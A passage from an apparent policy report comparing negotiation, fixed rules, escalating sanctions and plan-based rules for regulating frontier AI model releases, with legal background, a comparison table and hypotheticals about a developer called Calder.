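Even a strong speech claim may not lead to a remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about pressure on social media companies, the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling against federal officials because the plaintiffs had not shown standing. The NRA's suit also failed in the end. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an appeals court dismissed it in 2025 after finding that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated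 clearly established law.

If no speech is at stake, a developer would have to argue that officials exceeded their authority or ignored a required procedure. Courts usually hear such a claim only after a final decision. Brito describes how the Food and Drug Administration used this principle to keep its warning letters out of court. A phone call asking a developer to postpone a launch would be even harder to challenge.

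### Escalating sanctions

Some designs combine negotiation with rules. The best known is the enforcement pyramid in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the wide base with advice and persuasion, which should settle most problems. If a company does not fix the problem, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally revokes the company's license. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

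Persuasion works in this design because both sides know that penalties follow if it fails. Honest companies get advice instead of fines, and the regulator saves its effort for the others. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against capture by giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and letting them take part in the talks.

Federal AI policy has the bottom and top of such a pyramid but little in the middle. With Fable 5, officials went from a request to a worldwide shutdown in one day. They also did not publish the early-access framework, so no public interest group could check how they used it.

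### Rules that make a company follow its own plan

Plan-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow it. SB 53 works this way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Plans give officials evidence to learn from while the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose the methods.

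Some evidence from other industries supports requiring plans. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. But those states could measure the releases, while California cannot directly measure how much a safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a stricter version in which the regulator approves each company's rules and then enforces them. SB 53 has no approval step, so it depends more on companies writing good plans.

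| Approach | What it needs from the regulator | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Experts who can judge a company's claims quickly, a believable threat and restraint in using it | Companies hold back information, or officials play favorites |
| Fixed rules | Legal authority, enough knowledge to write the requirement and staff to keep it current | Companies meet an outdated requirement |
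| Escalating sanctions | Penalties of every size, inspection powers and a record of each company's conduct | The middle penalties are missing, or officials escalate unfairly |
| Plan-based rules | Experts who can spot a weak plan, and power to check what happens inside the company | Companies promise too little to enforce |

All four approaches need experts in government, and CAISI is so small that the government would struggle with any of them. In a negotiation, officials bargain with people who know far more about the model than they do, even though this approach may look easier because they can start without writing anything down.

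### A dangerous capability found a week before launch

Suppose a developer called Calder plans to release a model next Friday. Its staff discover that the model can guide a novice through making a deadly toxin and that the safeguards stop only half the attempts to get this help.

Negotiation could work very quickly. Calder calls CAISI, government chemists confirm the result over the weekend, and the two sides agree that Calder will launch the model without the dangerous abilities. But this depends on Calder choosing to call, and it may not if a rival is about to release a better model. Officials could then learn of the problem from the first victims.

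A fixed rule against releasing such a model without effective safeguards would stop Calder if the penalty were large enough. But if legislators had written the rule with only hacking in mind, Calder could release the model legally. A broader duty to report dangerous test results before release would at least warn officials about a risk the legislators had missed.

Under a system of escalating sanctions, the regulator would have to start with one of its more severe sanctions, a temporary order, because it would not have time to try advice, a warning and a fine first. It would then relax the order as Calder repaired the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar, though its standard of imminent catastrophic risk might be hard to meet.

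Under a plan-based rule, whether the launch is legal depends on what Calder wrote in its plan. The launch would break the law if Calder had promised to block 95% of attempts before releasing a model like this, but if it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it could argue that blocking half was enough. Under SB 53, it might also change the plan before the launch and publish its explanation up to 30 days later.

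Calder's case supports a fixed duty to report and a temporary power to stop a release, while leaving the repair to negotiation. Officials need to hear about the problem in time, but they don't have to know the right technical fix in advance.

### A company out of favor with the administration

Now suppose Calder's model is no more dangerous than one a rival has just released. Calder's chief executive has publicly attacked the president, and officials want to make things difficult for the company.

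In a negotiation, officials can ask Calder for another 30 days of testing and then for one more test. Each request sounds reasonable. Calder cannot see what they asked of its rival. If it sues, it may annoy the people who will review its next model.

Under a fixed rule, Calder can compare its results with the published threshold and launch if they comply. Officials might still investigate Calder more eagerly than its competitors. But to stop the release, they would have to identify a breach and defend their reasons before a judge, who could ask why the rival's model was acceptable.

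Escalating sanctions are probably the riskiest approach here, because a hostile regulator would have every penalty available and wide discretion over when to use each one. Publishing the triggers for each step would limit the danger, as would letting outside groups see how the regulator treated other companies.

Plan-based rules protect Calder only if its plan is clear. Officials could search a vague plan for a promise they can claim Calder broke. If they also had to approve the plan, they could keep finding faults in it. Vague wording would have helped Calder defend the dangerous launch, but it hurts the company here.

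### Positions in 2026

Wu suggests that regulated companies may prefer informal methods because formal procedures can paralyze them. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the most experience of case-by-case review, both want a codified process.

Officials rely on negotiation, but they are also open to fixed rules. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports, and Jeffrey Kessler of the export-control bureau expects the government to write more rules on releases.

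The Trump administration has changed its position the most. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed on developers. Less than 17 months later, he asked developers for early access to their models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI bill in 2024, but in 2026 he released proposals that would revive much of it.

Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, is close to being a critic who changed sides. He came to see some merit in the Biden administration's proposed AI rules but still has not endorsed them. Dean Ball, who drafted an early plan for preemption, now works at OpenAI, but that does not show that he has changed his mind.
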